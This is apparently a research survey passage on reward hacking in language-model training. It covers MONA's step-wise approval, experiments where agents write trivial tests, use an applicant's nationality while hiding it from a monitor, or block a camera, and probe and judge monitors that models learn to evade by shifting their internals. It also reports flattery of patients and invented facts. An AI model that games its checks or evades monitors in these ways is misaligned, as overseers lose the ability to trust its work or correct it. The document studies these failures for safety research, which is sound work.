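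Maximising the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty for departing from human-like behaviour provably guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and a better proxy allows a weaker penalty. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood sugar regulation, and in training a language model on human feedback, penalising differences in the situations the agent visited gave higher true reward than the usual penalty on differences in its actions.

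Using chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence weakens the objection of Cohen and colleagues but doesn't remove it. Switching completely to a behaviour to which the imitator assigns probability $2^{-20}$ would produce a chi-squared divergence of about a million, compared with a KL divergence of 13.9. But divergence is still measured from the imitator, so a behaviour that people reject produces little divergence if the imitator assigns it a fairly high probability. A strategy as rare and good as Move 37 would also produce as much divergence as an equally rare cheat.

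### Does training find anything new?

A base policy can restrict what an agent learns even without a penalty, because the agent learns from its own attempts and its first attempts come from the base policy. Researchers disagree about how much this restricts language models. They mostly study problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

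Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model more reliable on one but loses the other:

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. On a hard competition test, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that its trained version could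 solve.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The distance penalty can't be the cause either, since Yue and colleagues left it out of their training runs. When they added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell much lower. This is surprising, because the penalty is meant to preserve the base policy's behaviour, and they don't explain it. Copying solutions from a stronger model improved results at every number of attempts.

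Common training methods make it hard for a model to learn from problems it can't yet solve. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average reward. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the group has no effect on training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary training lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then selected problems at the edge of each model's ability, showed the model a few worked solutions from a teacher and trained it again. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. The gain required the teacher's solutions, so it doesn't show that a model can improve this much by exploring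 alone.

### The evidence for new abilities

Other results suggest that training can teach a model to solve new problems without outside help. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that models gained the ability to solve some during ordinary training and lost the ability to solve others. Training only on problems on which none of eight attempts had succeeded raised pass@256 above the base model's. The total that Yue and colleagues measured can therefore fall even as a model learns to solve new problems.

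*KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain for agents that search for information over many steps. The trained agent's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. But 16 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, since some of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed a hundred or more. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued that longer training keeps the trained model ahead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, reports a gain of about two points on first attempts and a loss of about three points in the best of 64 attempts.

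Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this definition excludes almost everything, because even random text would eventually contain the solution. It therefore only makes sense to call a solution out of reach within a given number of attempts.

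A model can also become far more likely to reach a solution by getting better at each step. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it completes the proof in about 0.08% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities in this way, because the model practises simple steps that it can then combine into longer chains of reasoning.

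In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes that the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can do each step but rarely combines them, training may teach the combination, as long as the model produces some complete solutions. If it can't do the steps, it needs other data first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some versions could do every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps was enough for them to start improving.

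### How many successes a rare strategy needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of this threshold in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on millions of simple text games, so they knew exactly how often each action occurred in the data. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the best choice is the hammer.

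Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch to the hammer at the right time when the hammer was common enough in the data. When players in the data had switched in at most one of 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Training instead reduced the small probability that the base models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

The expected number of groups of attempts with at least one hammer win, calculated from the base model before training, predicted which runs would succeed. When about 10 such groups were expected, one run in ten learned to switch. Half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. Dividing 102,400 attempts into many small groups worked in nine of ten runs, but dividing the same number into groups of 256 worked in only one of ten, since extra wins within a group add little.

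With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before. So the base policy was acting as a soft filter, but under the original training budget it blocked the switch almost completely. The researchers estimate that with about 40 times that budget, half of the runs would learn a switch ten times rarer. The models were tiny and the threshold varied with the training method, so the figure of 35 may not carry over to large models.

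The calculation is the same whether or not the designers would approve of the rare action. A cheat that the base policy hardly ever tries should also need a certain number of rewarded attempts before it spreads. A larger budget would then make both unfamiliar solutions and unfamiliar cheats more likely, and a short training run without cheating would be weak evidence that a longer one would be free of it too.

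### Why timid exploration costs more feedback

If people's comparisons supply the reward, a model that explores little also needs more of their time, because they can compare only the answers it produces. Suppose a model has two strong answers, 10 and 11 units better than its usual ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer a usual answer to the first about once in 22,000 comparisons, and to the second about once in 60,000. If the model only pairs the strong answers with usual ones, it would take tens of thousands of comparisons to find out which is stronger. If it pairs them with each other, people should prefer the better one 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons may be enough.

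*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) examined this problem for training on human feedback in general. Every earlier guarantee required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of the rewards. The paper presents an algorithm that avoids this growth, which some researchers had suspected was unavoidable, by choosing more carefully which answers to explore. These guarantees are for the worst case, and ordinary training may need far fewer comparisons.

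## Approving each step instead of rewarding the result

Limiting how far an agent can depart from human behaviour makes it hard for the agent to learn a plan that no person would have tried, even one that people would immediately recognise as good. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lets an agent learn unfamiliar plans as long as an overseer can foresee, step by step, that they are good. The agent is trained to optimize only the current step, and the overseer takes later consequences into account when approving it.

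The method is meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines two or more steps to earn a high reward that no single step would earn.

### What each kind of training rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step $i$ includes everything the agent earns afterwards:

$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA the credit is only

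$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

where $r_i^I$ is the reward for the present step and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make the forecast without seeing what the step led to.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. It can write thorough tests or trivial ones. Both kinds are correct, so both earn 0.1. With γ equal to 1, the credit works out as follows:

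| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA's credit for the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA gives it no reason to prefer either kind.

MONA doesn't restrict what the agent tries. The agent makes complete attempts, and the software then splits each one into single steps and trains on every step as if it were a whole task. The agent can therefore complete a hack and collect the final reward, but that reward doesn't reinforce the earlier step that set up the hack. In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both the MONA agent and the ordinarily trained agent tried multi-step hacks, but only the ordinarily trained agent learned them.

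### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, with the same feedback for both.

In the test-writing task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The agent then wrote the program. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later the agent with ordinary training switched to programs that always returned one fixed value. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on tests the researchers had held back.

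Some details of the setup probably made this hack unusually attractive. The reward included a penalty for long programs, which took between 0.2 and 1.0 points off a typical answer, while passing every test earned only 1 point. Trivial tests allowed much shorter programs. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored and learned.

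The reward also didn't favour varied tests over repetitive ones. The MONA agent's tests presumably stayed varied because the model already tended to write varied tests and training didn't discourage this. A model that initially tended to write trivial tests might have continued to do so.

In the loan task, the same model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent could average 0.4 using cash flow and 1 using nationality. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised references to it in the summary. The agent with ordinary training learned to use nationality without being detected, but the MONA agent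 did not.

In the camera task, an agent on a four-by-four grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The approval came from a program that calculated how well the intended strategy would do from each position. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that Google DeepMind released. With ordinary training, the agent used this hack in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never used the hack and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

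Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training on this task from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. Because it had already explored the hack, the change in incentives must account for the improvement.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Training can also count the rewards of the next few steps, a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. On the camera task, agents with accurate approval and a horizon of one step behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents often needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

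The researchers could easily find such a horizon here because they could count the boxes in the hole. A developer who can't recognise the hack can't use this method. The safe range also depends on the hack. In a version of the task where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead before it started hacking. Farquhar and colleagues accept that developers won't know how complicated a hack is and will have to choose a horizon cautiously.

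### Why hacking came back with simulated outcomes

Basing approval on what a step would lead to might seem better than basing it on someone's guess. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a separate copy of the model, which training didn't change, read it and made the loan decision. The summary earned approval if that decision was right.

The agent soon learned to make the summary more positive or negative depending on the applicant's nationality, and the second model's decisions followed the tone. Training still optimized only one step at a time, but the reward for that step now included the result of the decision, and nobody had judged whether the summary was sensible to write. The second model needed no information about any scheme, since it only had to react predictably to the tone.

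Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose point the overseer can't see |
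| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack paying off and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

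They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. With the prediction market, a more accurate forecast can easily defeat the purpose. Traders on the loan task might notice the slanted summaries and correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the slant.

### Preventing deception without recognising it

Most protection against reward hacking depends on someone noticing the hack and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues claim that MONA can work even when nobody notices. They imagine an agent that has to make money with a computer and discovers that it can email people ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, since this leads to more money later. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks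 that doing so is useful. The overseer doesn't need to have anticipated the trick.

The argument is sound for hacks that take several steps, but it depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent compresses and sends the code in a single step, that step both avoids the scanner's penalty and earns the reward. The argument also assumes that the steps that set up a hack don't look useful for some other reason. A harmful plan can still get through if every step in it looks useful, like plan D in the opening example. Farquhar and colleagues say they can't prove that short-sighted training rules out any particular class of hacks, because an agent might complete the first part of one for unrelated reasons. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

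When each step needs approval, the overseer has to recognise good steps instead of detecting bad plans. This is easier when hacks are subtle and useful steps have an obvious purpose, but harder when the useful steps are obscure too. The approach is close to what Yudkowsky recommended, an agent that chooses among strategies people have approved.

A developer can't tell from the reward alone whether the method has worked. In the test-writing task, a developer without the held-back tests would have seen only that MONA lowered the reward, and might have gone back to ordinary training.

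### What a single step can still do

MONA doesn't stop hacks that fit into one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA did nothing to prevent it. MONA also doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering its users, since each flattering reply can earn its reward immediately.

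Farquhar and colleagues used diagrams of what influences what to prove that a MONA agent choosing a step has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not its later rewards. Because the agent trains partly on approval, it gains by misleading the overseer within a step. Letting the agent explain its choice can help the overseer see the point of a good step, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make the agent more likely to mislead the overseer.

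MONA also doesn't remove goals that other training has given a model's character. The model may carry out a long plan to achieve them even though MONA never rewarded such plans.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and that no single step can do unacceptable damage. For an ordinary agent, a step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. A very capable agent might do great harm in one such step, and the researchers say they don't know how short its steps would have to be.

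### The strategies MONA gives up

MONA can still produce an agent that is better than its overseer. Suppose an expert can predict how much reward they would go on to earn after each possible action, and gives that prediction as the approval. If they would earn 5 after their usual action and 7 after another, the agent learns to take the other action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses the best action at every step in this way earns at least as much reward as the expert from every situation. If the approval instead predicts the reward from acting perfectly afterward, the agent earns the most reward possible.

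The loss comes from plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA agents won't learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good, just as they won't learn harmful ones. They think AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach this way. Giving up such moves would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, an incomprehensible plan that scores well could be a discovery or a reward hack, and overseers may not be able to tell which.

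In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time. Those systems could do only limited harm, and developers could probably still detect hacks and correct the reward, so the researchers recommended more monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all. Otherwise they saw MONA as preparation for much more capable systems.

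Some of the reasons for that advice have weakened since then. In the MIRI report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, and describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence on whether they also hack more often is mixed. These are hacks that people found, though. MONA is most useful against the ones people don't find, and it is hard to say how common those are.

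### Approval before MONA

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action $a$ with the highest $V(a)$, which is how good its operator would consider $a$ "upon reflection". The agent has no separate goal to pursue. *Approval directed agents* suggests that the overseer could rate very small decisions, such as how a chess program explores possible continuations instead of which move it plays. A program that makes billions of well-judged small decisions could become much smarter than the person whose judgement it follows. Christiano's overseer could also, hypothetically, rate decisions with the benefit of hindsight. MONA rules this out because hindsight would make the approval depend on outcomes.

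Process supervision, which rewards a model for the individual steps of its work, is closer to this approach in practice. Farquhar and colleagues credit it to Uesato and colleagues (2022), who used maths word problems, and also cite Lightman and colleagues (2023). But if training still adds up the rewards over the whole attempt, the agent learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward. The agents with ordinary training in the test-writing and loan tasks received step rewards too, and they still hacked the reward.

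According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, supervising the steps has since become a central problem in training for a different reason. As tasks get longer, a single reward at the end gives less and noisier information about each step. Work on step rewards usually aims to reach the best outcome sooner. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition for using them safely for that purpose. In any situation, an action that is worse for the outcome must never have the highest total of step rewards, or tie for it.

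This requirement makes sense if the outcome reward can be trusted. In the test-writing task, though, the hack was the plan with the highest outcome reward, so step rewards that met the requirement would have taught the agent to hack faster. MONA is useful precisely when the overseer's approval conflicts with the measured outcome and the approval is right.

### Doubts about short-sighted training

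Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted agents. If approval reflects the long-term value of an action, an agent may do best by planning far ahead to work out what the overseer will approve of. Ngo also pointed out that any approval function $M(s,a)$ has an equivalent reward for ordinary training:

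$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation. Suppose γ is 1, the present action has an approval of 5, and the best action in the next situation has an approval of 8. The agent receives 5 − 8 = −3 now and can receive 8 afterwards, for a total of 5. So it gains nothing by steering towards situations where approval is high.

The equivalence is correct, but it does not make MONA redundant. The reward in the formula subtracts the value of the next situation. The rewards in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments did not, and with those rewards, looking further ahead led to hacking. The equivalence does show that the protection comes from the credit each step receives, not from any short-sightedness in the agent's thinking.

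Ngo's more practical objection is that the overseer has to do too much. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, whereas the overseer has to judge the email straight away. To train AlphaGo this way, people would have needed to understand the advantages of its moves in advance, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

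Ngo also doubted that forecasts protect the overseer from manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda and might persuade the overseer. A vague one might leave out the propaganda, but it would also leave out much of what makes the novel good. Ngo thought that an overseer whose predictions are detailed enough to train a very capable agent can also be manipulated by them.

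That is the strongest challenge to using MONA to train agents far more capable than people. Farquhar and colleagues partly accept the trade-off, since they advise against simulating outcomes and expect to lose some performance. Whether a useful middle ground exists depends on how often people can see that a step is good without predicting its consequences in detail. Their three tasks were too short and simple to show how often people can do this.

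### Approval from a learned model

In all three tasks the approval was easy to produce, and on the camera task it came from a program that knew the intended strategy. Heath replaced that program with a model trained on examples. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The absence of hacking means little, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage a more complicated plan. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. With longer training, the agents might have learned the task or learned to hack. Heath also reran the simplest version of the original experiment, but the 91.5% and 0% figures come from Google DeepMind's own runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

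Heath's approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. To train the second predictor, someone first had to label examples of hacking. Labelling was easy with two boxes and a camera, but it requires someone to recognise a hack, which MONA was supposed to make unnecessary.

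## Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to work even when nobody recognises a hack. Developers of language models more often use a monitor to detect hacks during training. They can then penalise the attempts it flags, which makes the monitor's output part of the score, or discard them, which makes the monitor a filter. In the Atari experiments the blocked agents also received penalties, so those experiments didn't test blocking alone. Wong and colleagues applied the same monitors once as a penalty and once as a filter.

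Developers already discard attempts for other reasons. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes earlier methods that drop wrong answers. It also adds a method that filters attempts by the quality of their intermediate steps and by whether that quality is consistent with the grade given to the final answer.

### One group of four attempts

Group-based training compares each attempt with the average of its group. With $n$ attempts at the same problem, the credit for attempt $i$ is

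$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training makes attempts with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. Suppose a group contains an honest success, an honest failure, a hack that the monitor flags and a hack that it misses:

| Attempt | Reward | Credit with no monitor | Credit with a penalty of 3 | Credit with discarding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
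| Honest success | 3 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −2.25 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Flagged hack | 3 | +0.75 | −1.5 | No update |
| Unflagged hack | 3 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1 |

The penalty discourages the flagged hack as strongly as the failure, while discarding the hack adds no pressure against it. Under both methods, training reinforces the unflagged hack as much as the honest success. It also reinforces that hack more than it would without a monitor, because the group's average reward is lower.

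The penalty also creates a gap of 3 between two hacks that differ only in whether the monitor caught them, so training favours whatever made the uncaught one hard to catch. Discarding creates no such gap, because the flagged hack is left out of the comparison.

(Wong and colleagues also divide the credit by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes its size but not its sign. Discarded attempts still count towards the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy.)

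### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on three tasks, with 16 attempts per problem and ten runs of each set-up.

| Task | What the designers wanted | The hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming problems | A program that passes the tests | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | Agreement with a doctor's answer | Agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, which earns half marks |
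| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and good writing | Inventing facts, because detail counts double |

They used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge is a larger language model that reads only the answer. Neither had any information about the particular loophole.

The main comparison used the programming task, where hacking became dominant in all ten runs when there was no monitor. A standard penalty from either kind of monitor did not prevent this in most runs, because the models learned to evade both.

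### When hacking stops paying

Escape is only part of the explanation, because some penalties were too weak to begin with. On the programming task a successful hack earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, so they average $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 = 1.55$. If the monitor catches a share $c$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, a penalty of 3 makes hacking the worse choice only when

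$$3.5 - 3c < 1.55 - 3f, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c - f > 0.65$$

Wong and colleagues give the resulting rewards for an artificial monitor, which they made by randomly reversing 10% of the correct labels. The other two rows are calculated the same way from the real monitors' error rates before training.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Wrongly flagged | Average reward, hack | Average reward, honest attempt |
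| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

So hacking paid under the probe's penalty before the model had learned to escape anything, and under the judge's it roughly broke even.

Discarding has no such threshold. However accurate the monitor is, a hack that gets through keeps its full 3.5 points, well above the honest average. A better monitor makes these hacks rarer, which delays their spread but doesn't remove their advantage.

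A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because their errors were random and the model had no pattern to learn. Results also differed among four judges that scored about equally well before training. The model trained with the most capable judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the standard judge. Adding a second judge may do little to catch what the first one misses. In runs where the standard judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34% on the same answers.

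Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. On the easiest set, six of ten runs ended in hacking instead of all ten. The group formula may explain this, because a single hack among 16 attempts gets a credit of 2.25 if three of the others succeed honestly, but only 1.31 if eight do.

### What penalties did to the probe

To see whether training had changed the model's internals, Wong and colleagues ran the same answers through the original and the trained model and compared the probe's scores, which lie between 0 and 1. With the standard probe penalty, the scores fell by an average of 0.24, because the model's internal activity had shifted so that the probe was less likely to flag the same text. This shift didn't occur when training discarded flagged attempts instead.

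Hacks that the probe had missed from the start still spread, as expected from the four-attempt example. Discarding brought no benefit with judges. A judge doesn't read the model's internals, so there was no such shift to prevent.

When the penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward, fewer runs tended to end in hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but the internals tended to shift more (a much weaker correlation, −0.24), which put the monitor at greater risk. Light penalties didn't reduce hacking. The heaviest penalty subtracted points in proportion to the probe's score, and four in ten runs with it collapsed into useless answers.

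In one run, hacking never took hold, but the monitor still deteriorated. A very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of attempts at first, all of them wrongly, and almost none by the end. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks, the share it caught had also dropped, from 89% to 48%. Penalties triggered by false alarms alone had shifted the model's internals, so any later hack would have been harder to detect.

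Wong and colleagues worry that such shifts could also break other tools for inspecting a model without visibly changing its answers. Researchers disagree about whether to use a model's internals in training. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) defends studying the question. He doesn't know whether the practice would do more good than harm in leading models, but thinks it could plausibly help safety a great deal. The result for discarding suggests a way to use a probe during training and still trust it afterwards.

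Penalties may also work better if they change during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically review recent attempts and write new penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward alone eventually made the model worse on outside tests, whereas the evolving penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties also suppressed these habits in the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. Revising the penalties makes sense because a model can find the gaps in a fixed one, but it depends on the reviewing model recognising the new habits.

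### Hacking despite perfect labels

Wong and colleagues also used perfect labels to discard every hack before it could contribute to an update. Hacking still took over in four of ten runs.

The definition of a hack explains this result. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function, passed its own version and failed the real tests. Answers that replaced the function but still solved the problem stayed in training, as did those that failed even their own version. Rewarding the correct ones reinforced replacing the function as well as solving the problem. Penalising the hacks would have discouraged replacing the function, but discarding them did not.

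Discarding looked safer in an earlier round of the experiment, which the same team published in December 2025. With perfect labels, the hacking rate ended at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. But that round had only three runs per set-up, each half as long. Across all its monitors, hacking broke out in four runs with discarding and one with penalties. In one of the four, the monitor discarded more than half of the attempts, and the hacks it missed came to dominate the remaining attempts. At equal monitor accuracy, the share of problems the model solved was about 2.3 percentage points higher with discarding than with penalties.

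Probe penalties also gave different results in the two rounds, eliminating hacking in 2025 but mostly failing in 2026 when the standard probe was used. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of hacking on the same kind of task, whereas the standard 2026 probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from the programming task itself, it suppressed hacking again, but in new runs the model's internals shifted even more than with the standard probe. The same damage may therefore have gone unnoticed in 2025.

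Another experiment shows that filtering results can leave bad reasoning in place. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a language model wrote programs under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on faulty tests, and the researchers kept only the honest programs. After training on these without the encouraging prompt, the model cheated more, nearly as much as a model trained in the usual way on only cheats. Half of the honest programs came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and about a third with a stated intention to pass them. Cheating fell when the researchers used the same prompt for writing and training, so the filter alone didn't cause the increase. They also doubt that this effect explains why leading models cheat.

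### Removing hacks before training

Developers can also filter earlier, before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining numbers to reach a target. The model returned its answer and the test in separate files, so it could cheat by changing the target or the test. The researchers could always check whether the model had really solved the puzzle.

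Developers often prepare a model by training it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common, kept those that passed the test. Of the 15,599 solutions they kept, 1.2% were cheats that the test had failed to catch.

This small share of cheats had a large effect. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Several others learned to cheat when they first imitated the contaminated solutions, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats among 2,000 examples for three smaller models, and a higher share made cheating start sooner.

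They then compared remedies on the model that cheated most. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points, taken off the 1 point that a cheat earned, brought cheating below 20% and let honest performance keep improving, even though a cheat still earned more than a failure. When they instead removed the cheats from the worked solutions, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy.

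All cheating on this task involves changing a file, so the penalties could rely on a simple file comparison that catches every case, an advantage Wong and colleagues' monitors lacked. Filtering beforehand requires a reliable check of every worked solution, but only once. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where that check is feasible and penalties where it isn't. They didn't test discarding flagged attempts during reinforcement learning.

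Filtering the data works because the model then rarely tries the cheat, so there is little for training to reinforce. Filtering can't help when a model finds the cheat by itself, as two of the eight did. One of those two changed the target to a number it could reach, while the model that had imitated cheats almost always disabled the test. Cheating also spread to programming problems outside the puzzle. On one standard set, cheats rose from 3% to 38% of apparently successful solutions, and the penalties reduced that to as little as 15%.

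### Honest attempts that look suspicious

Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive monitors, which catch more hacks but also flag many answers that are not hacks. The table shows how their probes did on examples from each task before training.

| Task and setting | Hacks caught | Other answers wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming, strict | 13% | 0.8% |
| Programming, standard | 51% | 9.6% |
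| Programming, sensitive | 88% | 39.7% |
| Medical questions, sensitive | 75% | 48.1% |
| Biographies, sensitive | 68% | 32.2% |

The researchers set the three programming probes to flag 1%, 5% and 10% of innocent answers in the probes' training data. On the real task, the probe set to 10% flagged nearly 40% of innocent answers.

For the medical questions and biographies, Wong and colleagues combined sensitive monitors with easier problems. They discarded attempts flagged by probes and penalised attempts flagged by judges. On the medical questions, discarding cut flattery by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The judge's penalty cut flattery by 23.2 points with no measured loss of performance. Both results match a model trained without the loophole, although the model had flattered some patients even before training. On the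 biographies, discarding cut invention by 9 points. The judge's penalty cut it by 86 points, but only 32% of the model's factual claims were correct, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

A probe with a false-alarm rate of 48% did surprisingly little harm on the medical questions. If false alarms fall at random, the model learns much the same from the remaining answers as it would have from the discarded ones. But performance was averaged over all questions, and nobody measured whether the model still gave as wide a variety of good answers.

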